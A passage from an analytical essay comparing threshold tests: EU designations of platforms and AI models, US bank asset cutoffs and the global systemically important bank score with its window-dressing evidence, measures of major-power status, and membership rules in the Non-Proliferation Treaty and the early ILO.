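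A simple threshold can also be open to argument. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, reaching 45 million monthly users is enough for designation, even if a platform can show that it is harmless. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* says that the Commission designated Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, after all three reported user numbers above the threshold. Roblox's case was routine, although it had only about 46.6 million users. ChatGPT reported about 159 million for its search function, but the Commission still had to decide whether a chatbot that searches the web is a search engine.

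Companies also sue over purely numerical thresholds. The fashion retailer Zalando argued that the Commission should count only the visitors who saw other sellers' products on its site, not all 83 million. The General Court rejected this argument in 2025 because Zalando could not distinguish those visitors from the rest. Heavy duties therefore seem to lead to litigation as much as the right to rebut a presumption does.

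A more specific drawback of the hybrid is delay, which harms different people under the two laws. Under the Digital Markets Act, Apple and Microsoft had no duties for iMessage and Bing during the Commission's five-month investigation. If the Commission had decided to designate the services, the public would have gone without protection in the meantime. Under the AI Act, a provider above the threshold has to comply until the Commission accepts its arguments, so a slow decision harms the provider. The AI Act's arrangement is better for a severe risk, provided the duties do little harm to a provider that turns out to be right.

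Designation below the numerical threshold should also take effect faster under the AI Act than under the DMA. Article 52 does not require a long market investigation, and the duties begin as soon as the Commission informs the provider, whereas the DMA gives firms six months to prepare. AI developers replace their models quickly, so a procedure as slow as the cloud investigations could end with a decision about a model that its developer had already retired.

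The Commission can apply the criteria only to a model it knows about. AWS and Azure were well known, and their competitors had reason to complain about them. A small developer that trained a dangerous model with 8 × 10^24 operations might attract no attention. At present the guidelines require a provider to notify the Commission only when its compute, or its modification of another company's advanced model, passes a set figure. Below that, the Commission depends on its own monitoring, complaints and the scientific panel. The criteria can therefore cover a model that the threshold misses if officials notice it, but the DMA's cases are poor evidence that they would notice one from a small developer.

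AI designations also go out of date sooner. A gatekeeper stays designated as its service changes, but the AI Act designates individual models, and each large pretraining run begins a new model. If a developer kept training its most capable models with just under 10^25 operations, the Commission would have to decide on each model separately or lower the threshold.

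## Asset thresholds and weighted scores in bank regulation

Bank regulators have used both a single threshold and a weighted score for more than a decade. In the United States, the tier of rules that applies to a bank depends largely on its total assets. Regulators also use an international score, built from about a dozen measures, to identify the banks whose failure could damage the world economy. Researchers have studied how banks react to both tests.

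### The $50 billion cutoff

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, put stricter rules on American banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks had to hold more assets that they could sell quickly and more capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. They also faced regular stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession.

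Many economists believe that banks endanger the financial system by being interconnected or complex rather than large. The Congressional Research Service's *The $50 Billion Threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act* points out that an asset threshold is a simple and cheap test if size correlates well with those properties. It also reports a concern that risky activities could move to lenders outside banking law. Dodd-Frank left a council to designate the most important nonbank firms, and its designation of the insurer MetLife led to a court case. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* adds that a size test leaves little room for avoidance, but that relying on one figure creates "cliff" effects.

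Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the act's thresholds responded to them by increasing their assets and loans more slowly. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, showed banks bunching just under $10 billion in assets, a lower threshold that triggers a cap on debit-card fees and further stress tests.

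Many banks that crossed $10 billion in assets did so by merger. They took in deposits more slowly as they approached the cutoff, then bought other banks. This makes sense if the cost of the rules is mostly fixed. Suppose the rules cost a bank $3 million a year and it earns 1% a year on its assets. Growing from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion brings in $2 million a year, less than the rules cost, but buying a bank with $2 billion in assets brings in $20 million. A rule meant for large banks can therefore encourage a bank to become much larger in one step.

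The rules that began at $50 billion seem to have cost banks little. Alvero, Ando and Xiao inferred the cost in 2023 from how many banks had limited their growth to stay below the threshold. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) reports the 2023 estimate that Dodd-Frank's requirements cost a bank just above $50 billion about $4 million a year. Only $1 million of that, or 0.002% of the bank's assets, came from the rules that began at $50 billion.

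A fixed cutoff also covers more banks over time without any change in the law. Marsh and Jacobs note that inflation raises the value of a bank's loans, which increases its recorded size. A bank with $37 billion in assets in 2010 that grew by 4% a year, about as fast as the American economy, would have reached $50 billion in 2018.

### The cutoff moves to $250 billion

In 2018 Congress raised the cutoff to $250 billion in assets but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules, in some circumstances, to banks with at least $100 billion. The next year, regulators used this discretion to sort those banks into four categories.

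| Category | Test for an American bank |
|---|---|
| I | Globally important according to the weighted score |
| II | Assets of $700 billion OR cross-border activity of $75 billion |
| III | Assets of $250 billion OR $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure |
| IV | Assets of $100 billion, without qualifying for a higher category |

Short-term wholesale funding is money that a bank borrows for short periods from lenders that tend to withdraw it in a crisis, such as other financial firms. The added criteria let regulators move a riskier bank into a higher category before its assets reach the cutoff. But Siedlarek and Wang explain that asset size decides the category of most banks.

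The change in the law also provides a test of whether the cutoffs cause bunching. Siedlarek and Wang compared the sizes of American banks before and after the change, using quarterly data from 2016 to 2023. Under the old rule, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. That share fell once the cutoff was gone, and banks crossed $50 billion about twice as often. A new cluster appeared just below $100 billion, and a weaker one below $250 billion. Because the clusters moved with the cutoffs, the law is a more likely explanation than anything special about those sizes.

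The new cutoffs did not stop banks from growing. Five banks rose above $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it, but these are too few to show a trend. Banks seem to wait below a cutoff for a while and then cross it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the summary of its 2023 review, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew quickly past $100 billion in assets, from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. The old $50 billion cutoff would have put SVB under the stricter rules throughout that period. Under the new framework it faced higher standards only from 2021, with a long transition, and it never reached $250 billion.

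SVB had put much of its depositors' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Regulators closed it on 10 March, when it had about $209 billion in assets. The government guaranteed all of its deposits because officials feared runs on other banks. They evidently thought a bank below the $250 billion cutoff could endanger the system.

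The letter introducing the Federal Reserve's (2023) review, which Michael Barr led as vice chair for supervision, called SVB's failure a "textbook case of mismanagement" and also faulted the Fed's own supervisors. The review concluded that the framework adopted after the 2018 law had lowered SVB's capital and liquidity requirements and encouraged less assertive supervision. It acknowledged that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

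Late designation also affected supervisors' view of the bank. While SVB counted as a smaller firm, they rated its liquidity strong and gave it only the limited reviews meant for such firms. The team that supervised larger banks took over in 2021 and inherited these good ratings, which made it harder to downgrade the bank.

A second review found fault with supervision, not with the cutoff. *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports its initial findings, which Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, announced in September 2026. The consulting firm Starling Advisory Group found that Fed staff knew, or should have known, about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. They delayed because they were afraid to act without certainty and nobody was sure who had the authority to decide. Starling found that neither the 2018 changes nor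 any directive from Randal Quarles, the vice chair who had overseen them, caused the delay. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had objected to the firm's ties to Quarles, said that the review appeared to "rewrite history". The Fed has not released the full report.

The two reviews contradict each other about why supervisors were slow, but a slow response in 2022 doesn't settle whether the cutoff mattered, because SVB was already in category IV by then. Starling's finding about the delay reveals little about the two years in which the bank tripled in size under lighter rules, or about whether more capital would have helped. However, supervisors noticed problems with SVB's interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations and issued no formal finding until November 2022. Raising the cutoff postponed the stricter rules by about two years, but the evidence that this caused the failure is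 weak.

Size was also a poor guide to SVB's problems. ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 94% of its deposits were uninsured, many of them from technology start-ups backed by the same kind of investor, and that the unrealised losses on its securities exceeded its capital. A bank half as large with deposits and losses in the same proportions would have been just as fragile. The extra criteria for category III did not cover SVB either, because none of them measured these weaknesses directly. Another criterion for uninsured deposits, joined by OR, could have covered SVB when it had $71 billion in assets, but legislators in 2018 would have had to know which weakness to look for.

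### A score for global banks

The weighted score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. SVB never had to calculate one because the United States requires it only of banks in categories I to III. The method comes from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up, publishes the resulting list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) each year.

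The score has five categories, each with a weight of 20%. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the American version, sets out the calculation. For each of twelve indicators, a bank divides its own figure, *x*, by the total for a worldwide sample of large banks, *X*. It multiplies each share by the indicator's weight, *w*, and adds the results:

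score = 10,000 × the sum of *w* × (*x* / *X*)

Multiplying by 10,000 expresses the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A bank with 1% of the world total on every indicator would score 100. The cutoff is 130, so a bank qualifies if its weighted average share is at least 1.3%.

An invented bank shows how the parts add up. Indicators in the same category have equal weights.

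| Category | Bank's share of each world total | Average share | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures 1.4% | 1.4% | 28 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on financial firms 1.0%, debts to them 1.3%, securities issued 1.0% | 1.1% | 22 |
| Substitutability | Payments 0.6%, assets held for clients 0.3%, underwriting 1.5% | 0.8% | 16 |
| Complexity | Derivatives 3.0%, trading and available-for-sale securities 1.5%, hard-to-value assets 1.5% | 2.0% | 40 |
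| Cross-border activity | Claims 1.4%, liabilities 1.2% | 1.3% | 26 |
| Total | | | 132 |

The bank qualifies as a G-SIB by two points. Its size contributes 28 points, the same as for a bank with 1.4% of every indicator, but its large derivatives business makes up for its small role in payments and custody. The rule limits this kind of compensation in one category, substitutability, by capping its points at 100. Without the cap, a specialist that averaged 12% of the world's payments, custody and underwriting would get 240 points from that category and qualify even if it did nothing else.

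A G-SIB must hold extra capital, set as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. This surcharge is 1% for scores from 130 to 229, and it rises by half a percentage point for each further 100 points until it reaches 2.5%. At 530 points it rises to 3.5%. If the invented bank has $600 billion in risk-weighted assets, it must hold another $6 billion in capital once its score reaches 130.

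No bank is in the 3.5% group. Regulators try to keep it empty so that the prospect of entering it discourages growth, according to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026). Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, reports that the November 2026 list has the same 29 banks as the year before, with JPMorgan Chase alone at 2.5%. Only BNP Paribas, which moved up, and Japan's MUFG, which moved down, changed groups. Of the five categories, complexity most influenced the changes in scores.

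The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2025) explains that the published groups also reflect supervisory judgement, so a bank's group can differ from the one its score implies. This method resembles the European hybrids, except that its score already combines many criteria before anyone exercises judgement.

### Banks in December

Most of the indicators measure a bank's position on 31 December, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking for a few days, a practice regulators call window dressing.

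Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, compared American G-SIBs' indicators in the fourth quarter with the rest of the year. Over-the-counter derivatives, contracts that banks trade directly with each other and with clients, fell by 13.4%. Total exposures, the measure of size, fell by 0.8%, too little to be statistically significant.

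Banks might reduce derivatives every December for other reasons, so *How Do Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2021) looked for signs that the surcharge was responsible. It found that the drop was larger at G-SIBs than at other banks and had grown since the surcharges began. Interest-rate swaps, in which two parties exchange fixed and variable interest payments, accounted for most of the drop.

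Swaps are convenient to cut because the score counts their notional amount, the sum on which the parties calculate interest. Two banks with opposite swaps of $1 billion can cancel them and remove $1 billion from each bank's total, even though neither had much to lose on the pair. For the invented bank, derivatives contribute 20 of the 132 points. Cutting them by 13.4% removes 2.7 points, leaving 129.3, which rounds down to 129. The bank then avoids designation and $6 billion in extra capital. It would have to cut its total exposures by about 9% to get the same result.

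European banks lower their scores in more than one way. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečník (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, estimated quarterly scores for a large sample of EU banks and tracked them around the reporting date. Global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) cut their derivatives and their claims on and debts to other financial firms. The reductions were large enough to lower some banks' surcharges or keep them off the G-SIB list. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, found larger reductions at banks that had more to gain or whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. They warn that the score may understate these banks' importance and rank them in the wrong order.

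A later study of banks worldwide suggests that banks respond to the cutoffs themselves. Pliszka and Schlam (2025), in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found that G-SIBs reduced the relevant exposures at year-end by about twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early the next year. The pattern was strongest at banks close to the edge of a group or with high surcharges.

Other banks also shrink in December, so not all of the decline is window dressing. The Basel Committee paper *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) tries to estimate how much of it is, using data from the Committee's own impact study. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*, the answer is about half of the year-end contraction. Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, dispute that the evidence is robust.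 However, they have an interest in the answer, the studies mostly agree despite using different samples, and the reversal in January is difficult to explain as a real change of business.

There is less evidence that the surcharge changes what banks do for the rest of the year. Migueis and Peirce (2025) found only limited evidence that banks near a surcharge cutoff held back the growth of their activities. The score may therefore have changed banks' December figures more than the risks it was meant to reduce.

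Banks have thus gamed asset cutoffs and the score in different ways. A bank staying below $50 billion had to make fewer loans or take fewer deposits, which hurt its customers somewhat but kept the bank smaller. A G-SIB can cut the indicator that is cheapest to change, as the theory of manipulated scores predicts, and restore it in January. Size barely moved in the American data, so a test on size alone would have been harder to manipulate than the five-part score. But it would have ignored the differences in complexity and interconnectedness that the score was designed to measure.

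Naylor (2024) points out that year-end window dressing by a few banks changes the requirement for every bank, even those that make no cuts, because each bank's score depends on its share of a total. If cuts by other banks reduce the world total of derivatives by 10%, a bank that held 3.0% of the total and keeps the same dollar amount now holds 3.3%, and its score rises by about 2.2 points. A bank with a score of 128 would then become a G-SIB because other banks had cut their derivatives.

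### Averages instead of snapshots

Finadium reports that in March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed replacing each indicator's year-end value with its average over the year. This would keep the same indicators and weights but make temporary cuts nearly useless. If the invented bank reduced its derivatives by 13.4% for December only, its average for the year would fall by about 1.1%. Its score would fall by 0.2 points instead of 2.7, and it would remain a G-SIB. To lose 2.7 points, it would have to keep its derivatives at the lower level all year, which would be a real reduction in the activity the score measures.

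The Committee appears not to have adopted a final version. When the Federal Reserve proposed its own averaging rule in March 2026, the latest Basel revision it cited dated from July 2018. Its proposal would require daily averages for the figures that banks can most easily adjust, including derivatives, trading securities, and claims between financial firms. It would require monthly averages for some others, to limit the cost of collecting them. Large American banks already keep much of the daily data for other purposes. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that on 1 December the Fed was preparing to finalise the rule.

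Averaging removes the advantage of choosing the date, but it doesn't fix a poor indicator, because a bank can still cancel swaps permanently while keeping the same risks. The Fed would also make the surcharge rise in smaller steps, which would reduce the reward for staying just under one. For a bank with $600 billion in risk-weighted assets, slipping under a half-point step lowers required capital by $3 billion, while slipping under a step of a tenth of a point would lower it by only $0.6 billion. A bank at the entry cutoff of 130 would still have far more at stake.

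### When every bank grows

Because the score measures shares, it does not change if all banks grow at the same rate. The sample's scores add up to 10,000, apart from the cap on substitutability, so one bank's score can rise only if another's falls.

American G-SIBs also calculate a second score, and the higher of the two resulting surcharges applies. The second score replaces the substitutability category with short-term wholesale funding. In the other categories, it multiplies each of the bank's figures by a fixed coefficient instead of dividing it by a changing world total. The Fed chose fixed coefficients in 2015 so that a bank's score would depend only on its own figures, which makes planning easier. The drawback is that inflation and economic growth push the score up.

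From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the combined relative scores of the eight American G-SIBs fell by 3%, while their fixed-coefficient scores rose by 18%. The Fed attributes some of the rise to changes in the economy rather than greater risk. It proposes to divide the coefficients by 1.2 and then adjust them every year for the growth of American GDP, including inflation. It would not raise them if GDP shrank, because that would increase surcharges in a recession. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (Campbell, Flowers and colleagues, 2026), written for a lobby group of large banks, argues that the Fed's proposal only partly corrects for past growth.

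The choice of yardstick matters most when banks grow faster than the economy. Suppose the hypothetical bank starts with 132 points under every method, then all large banks grow by 40% while GDP grows by 20%.

| What the score compares the bank with | New score |
|---|---|
| Other large banks | 132 |
| Fixed dollar amounts | 185 |
| The size of the economy | 154 |

The relative score does not show that every bank on the list has become larger compared with the economy that would have to absorb its failure. The fixed score treats all growth as added risk, including the part that only keeps pace with the economy. Comparing banks with GDP avoids both problems, at least if the damage from a failure depends on the bank's size relative to the economy.

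The Fed's one-time adjustment is harder to defend than its yearly one. The Fed chose 1.2 because the two scores had drifted about 20 percentage points apart, so it treated the relative score as the correct measure of how risk changed. But according to the Fed's data, the big American banks have grown faster since 2020 than their earlier trend. If large banks elsewhere did the same, the relative score would not have reflected the increase, and the adjustment would remove some real risk from the fixed score.

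*Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the Fed plans to move the asset thresholds for its tiers of large banks, and that banks hope it will link them to economic growth. The Fed is also considering adjusting the dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years. If the economy grew by 5% a year, including 2% inflation, a $100 billion cutoff linked to growth would reach about $128 billion after five years, while one linked to prices would reach about $110 billion. A bank that started with $90 billion and grew at the same rate as the economy would then have about $115 billion, which is above the price-linked cutoff but below the growth-linked one.

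## Deciding which states are major powers

The Financial Stability Board publishes a list of the banks that matter most, but no authority does the same for states. Researchers who study war need such a list, so they have written their own. Many examine only "politically relevant" pairs of states, usually neighbours and any pair that includes a major power, because most other pairs have almost no chance of fighting. With 190 states, adding one major power to the list can add as many as 189 pairs to each year of data.

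The most widely used list comes from the Correlates of War project, founded by J. David Singer and Melvin Small. It counts the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as the major powers of the Cold War. *Conceptual and Operational Rules for Major Powers*, an appendix to a book by the political scientist Vesna Danilovic, compares this list with others. Jack Levy adds West Germany, while Kenneth Waltz counts only the United States and the Soviet Union.

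### Strength, reach and recognition

Danilovic finds three criteria for major-power status in the literature, used alone or together. The first is strength, and the classic versions of it have logical problems. For the historian Leopold von Ranke, a great power had to be able to hold out against all the others combined. A state that strong would be so dominant that it is hard to see why any other state should count as a great power. Under a milder version, a great power must be able to match any other single power, but major powers are rarely that equal. A third version, that a great power must be able to fight a major war, is circular because historians call a war major when major powers fight it.

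The second criterion is reach beyond a state's own region. According to Lawfare, a site on law and security, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro counted a state as a great power only if it could sustain operations in another region without help, at a level similar to the strongest state's. Very few states meet this requirement. Austria-Hungary and Japan are on the standard list, but Danilovic notes that they rarely had ambitions outside Europe and Asia respectively.

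The third criterion is status. The best-known account is in Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977), which compares the great powers to a club with a membership rule. The club must have at least two members of comparable standing, all in the front rank militarily. Other states must also recognise that each member has special rights and duties, such as a say in matters that affect the peace of the whole system, and the member's own leaders and people must believe this too.

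Bull's rule requires a state to meet every criterion, so a strong army is not enough. Bull concluded that Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany were not great powers, because neither they nor others saw them as having a great power's responsibilities. Singer and Small, by contrast, count Germany as a major power until 1945.

Danilovic considers status the hardest of the three criteria to apply. States first recognised great powers formally at the Congress of Vienna in 1814, so a formal test cannot cover earlier periods. Researchers can only speculate about informal expectations, and they can judge whether a state behaves like a great power only after it has acted.

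### An average of six shares

Strength is easier to put into a formula. Singer's project also produced the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a state's shares of six world totals. It resembles the score for global banks but has no built-in cutoff.

| Share of world total | State P | State R |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 20% | 5% |
| Urban population | 15% | 7% |
| Iron and steel production | 35% | 8% |
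| Energy consumption | 15% | 20% |
| Military spending | 8% | 45% |
| Military personnel | 12% | 8% |
| Average (the index) | 17.5% | 15.5% |

P ranks first, although R spends more than five times as much on its armed forces. If the index left out iron and steel, R would lead by 17% to 14%.

The real index produced a similar result. For 2007, it gave China about 20%, the United States 14% and India 7%. Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, doubts that many experts would rank India third, far ahead of France, Germany and Britain. The index also showed the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, just as the Soviet failure to keep up with new technology was speeding the country's decline.

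These errors come largely from the choice of indicators. Three of the six count people, and two measure the scale of industry and energy use. Only military spending gives much indication of how advanced a state's equipment might be. A state that made half the world's steel and scored zero on the other five indicators would score 8.3% overall, more than India did in 2007. Steel was a reasonable guide to military strength when wars depended on battleships and artillery, but it is a poor one now. Weighting the indicators equally makes this worse, because a large population counts several times.

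### Output multiplied by output per head

Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, explains the errors differently. Indicators such as population and GDP measure a state's assets but ignore its liabilities. A populous country may produce a great deal and raise a large army, but it also has to feed, govern and police its people, which leaves less for use abroad. Beckley would ideally subtract these costs. As an approximation, he multiplies GDP by GDP per head:

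GDP × (GDP / population) = GDP² / population

On Beckley's measure, if two countries have the same GDP but one has four times as many people, the more populous one gets a quarter of the other's score. On Lind's figures for 2023, China's GDP was 130% of America's after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, but its score was only 36%.

The formula can lower a country's score when it gains people who do not make it weaker. Suppose 100 million people produce $20,000 each, and the country then gains a poor region where 50 million people produce $5,000 each. Total output rises from $2 trillion to $2.25 trillion, but the score falls by 16%. As a rough rule, new people lower the score if they produce less than half the national average. That is reasonable if the region costs the government more than it contributes, but the formula applies the same discount whatever a government spends on its poorer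 citizens.

Lind points out that the Soviet Union's GDP per head never exceeded 37% of the American figure, yet it built world-class space and nuclear programmes by depriving its people of basic goods. GDP per head is also an average, so it doesn't show differences within a country. About 50 million people live in Beijing and Shanghai, where incomes are much higher than in China as a whole.

Lind nevertheless finds that Beckley's product separates great powers from other states. She compared several measures with scholars' lists of great powers from 1820 to 1990. GDP also separated the two groups, but GDP per head alone did not, since many small countries are rich. She mainly disputes Beckley's conclusion from the product that China "lags far behind" the United States. The typical great power in her data had 15% of the leading state's score, so China's 36% is high.

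### Cutoffs from the historical record

To find out how much strength a great power needs, Lind took each great power's figures at one point in every decade and expressed them as a percentage of the leading state's. The leading state was Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States afterwards. She treated the middle half of these percentages as the normal range and the lower end of that range as the threshold.

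| Measure, as a share of the leading state's | Normal range | Median | China | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45% | 27% | 130% | above the median | above the median |
| GDP × GDP per head | 8–28% | 15% | 36% | above the median | above the median |
| Military spending | 23–105% | 48% | 32% | 5% | 7% |
| Military personnel | 88–267% | 175% | 153% | 18% | 14% |

Only the United States and China pass all four cutoffs. Japan and Germany have the economies of major powers but not the armed forces. India and Russia are close to the economic cutoffs and far below the one for military spending. However, the Correlates of War project's own updated list counts Germany and Japan as major powers again from 1991.

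Requiring a state to meet all four cutoffs is a stricter test than it looks. Each cutoff is the 25th percentile of the historical great powers' results, so about a quarter of those results fall below it. If failures on the four measures were independent, only about 32% of the historical cases would pass all four. The failures surely overlap, so the true share is probably higher, but it cannot be much above 75%. Failing one measure is therefore weak evidence that a state is not a great power. Lind's case against counting Russia as a great power is stronger because Russia fails both military measures and has been unable to defeat Ukraine.

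Her cutoffs are also relative. If the United States cut its military spending by 70%, Germany would pass the military spending cutoff without increasing its own spending.

Another difficulty is that Lind takes the scholars' lists as correct and judges the measures by how well they reproduce them. The scholars considered status and influence as well as size, so the cutoffs show how much material strength states called great powers usually had, which is not quite the same as how much a state needs to act like one.

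### Measuring status separately

Volgy, Corbetta and colleagues (2011) make recognition an explicit criterion in *Major Powers and the Quest for Status in International Politics*. They look for states with unusual capabilities, unusually extensive foreign policy activity and unusually high status in the eyes of other states, with a cutoff for each. Researchers often estimate status from diplomatic representation, such as how many countries send diplomats to a state and what rank those diplomats hold.

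The three results can differ. A major power is "status consistent" if other states give it about as much standing as its strength and activity suggest. An overachiever receives more standing than that, and an underachiever receives less. A strict AND test would exclude a strong state that others did not recognise, but this classification can include it and record the mismatch.

Corbetta, Volgy and Rhamey (2013), in *Major Power Status (In)Consistency and Political Relevance in International Relations Studies*, applied the classification to the years 1950 to 2001. They object that the Correlates of War list treats all major powers as equal in status and so as equally likely to become involved in distant conflicts. The list gives France and the United States the same standing throughout the Cold War. The 2011 book classifies France as an overachiever and Japan, which Singer and Small's list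 drops after 1945, as an underachiever. It also finds mismatches in the Soviet and Russian record.

Measuring status is worthwhile only if it adds something to measures of strength. In *Remeasuring Status*, a University of Chicago thesis, Yu examined more than 1,500 yearly observations of countries between 1960 and 2015 and found that states' attributes and the recognition they received were correlated but distinct. A researcher who used strength alone would therefore often get a state's status roughly right, but would misjudge states whose status was higher or lower than their strength suggested.

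### Recognition as a criterion

Recognition is a different kind of criterion from measures of size, such as steel output, because it consists entirely of what other governments think of a state. Whether it belongs in a test depends on what the test is for.

A researcher who wants to know which states could fight a serious war against the strongest one should leave out recognition, because a state's army is just as dangerous without it. But Bull wanted to know which states have an accepted say in running international affairs. Recognition is part of having that say, so steel production and military spending cannot substitute for it.

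If a test for major powers relies on recognition, its result also depends on whose recognition counts. Røren argues that states usually seek status from particular "social clubs", each with its own criteria for entry, rather than from the world as a whole. His article *The Belligerent Bear* found that after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, American public debate increasingly treated it as a great power, while its status in the G-8 group of leading economies fell.

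Miller, Cramer and colleagues argue that governments also award status for following international norms. A test that includes recognition may therefore partly measure good behaviour. States that want the status will adapt to whichever audience decides, whether it rewards restraint or force.

Such a test most disadvantages newly powerful states. Clunan, in *Constructivism's Micro-Foundations*, notes that the ranking established by the last great-power war may lag behind shifts in material power. Singer and Small, for example, count China as a major power from 1950, when its army entered the Korean War and fought American troops, but the United States did not recognise the government in Beijing until 1979. A test that required American recognition would have excluded China for those 29 years.

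Under an AND test, existing members can keep a newcomer out by withholding recognition, and they have an interest in doing so because each new member dilutes their influence. Under an OR test, a declining power can stay in on reputation alone. A score would let old prestige make up for lost strength. Formal seats and treaty categories can prolong these advantages.

Excluding a state from the major powers may also be dangerous. *Status and World Order*, by Larson, Paul and Wohlforth, describes how uneven growth opens a gap between a state's power and its prestige. Some theories hold that only a major war can close this gap. Becoming stronger does not always make a state feel accepted, either. Musgrave's *The Gilded Giraffes* cites Iver Neumann's argument that Russia never felt accepted as a great power, even after the Napoleonic Wars, when it was plainly one of the strongest states in Europe.

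## Membership tests in treaties and international organisations

A treaty needs a membership test that governments will accept for decades, and the governments negotiating it usually know how each possible test would classify them. Scholars can revise their lists of major powers at any time because no state gains or loses anything when the lists change.

### A date as the cutoff

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, sorts states by a single historical fact. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear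 weapons and must accept international inspections of their nuclear material.

No state could rush to meet this test, because the cutoff date had passed 18 months before the treaty opened for signature. If the negotiators had chosen 1 January 1970 instead, a government close to having a bomb would have had 18 months to explode one and claim the better status.

The date is an inaccurate test of which states have nuclear weapons, because it misses four of the nine. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, although it has never confirmed this. The test could also produce false positives, since the original five would remain nuclear-weapon states under the treaty even if they destroyed every warhead.

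The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. A test based on actual possession would be more accurate, but it would have undermined the treaty, because any state that built a bomb would escape the ban on having one. The rule worked as intended with South Africa, which dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. But India, Pakistan and Israel would have to disarm to join, and they have never joined, so even the treaty's promise not to spread nuclear weapons does not bind them. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

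### States of chief industrial importance

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, tried to choose its leading members by statistics. It reserved eight seats on its Governing Body for the states of "chief industrial importance". Gidney explains in *The Development Dichotomy* that Britain had wanted permanent seats for the main victors of the First World War, but Belgium's representative did not accept that winning a war qualified a state to oversee labour standards. A committee of experts in London therefore had to define industrial importance.

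The committee chose seven indicators. The leading state on each indicator scored 100, and the others scored in proportion. Figures the ILO published in 1921, which leave out the United States, show how India and Switzerland compared.

| Indicator | Weight | India | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial population | 2 | 61.5 | 7.6 |
| Horsepower used in industry | 2 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| Merchant fleet | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
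| Length of railways | 1 | 92.3 | 7.9 |
| Industrial share of the population | 1 | 9.1 | 92.7 |
| Railways relative to area | 1 | 3.8 | 37.7 |
| Horsepower per head | 1 | 0.9 | 46.0 |
| Weighted total | | 252.5 | 213.5 |

India came eighth and Switzerland ninth, yet in 1919 Switzerland had received a seat and India had not. The committee lacked the data to apply its formula in time, and its British member admitted that it chose states "popularly supposed to be of chief industrial importance". The American representative also opposed seats for India and Canada because the British Empire already had six votes in the organisation. When the United States did not join, the Governing Body gave the American seat to Denmark, which came fourteenth in the 1921 figures.

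India objected within days. It was still a colony, and the British government appointed its delegation, so a seat for India would also strengthen Britain. The delegation argued that the test should reflect how many workers the ILO's rules would affect, and it attacked the use of ratios. It said that a model state built in a Geneva garden, with two inhabitants and one industrial worker, would rank fourth in the world under the committee's method. This is correct, since such a state could score 100 on each of the three ratios, and its 300 points would put it ahead of Canada, which had 291.

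India's place depended heavily on how the committee combined the indicators:

| Method | India's place |
|---|---|
| The committee's weights | 8th |
| Equal weights for all seven indicators | 9th |
| The committee's weights without the three ratios | 4th |
| Adding up each state's rank on each indicator | 11th |

Equal weights would also have put Japan tenth, behind Norway. Gidney reports that an ILO committee considered adding up ranks in 1922, a method India's delegation called "hopelessly unscientific".

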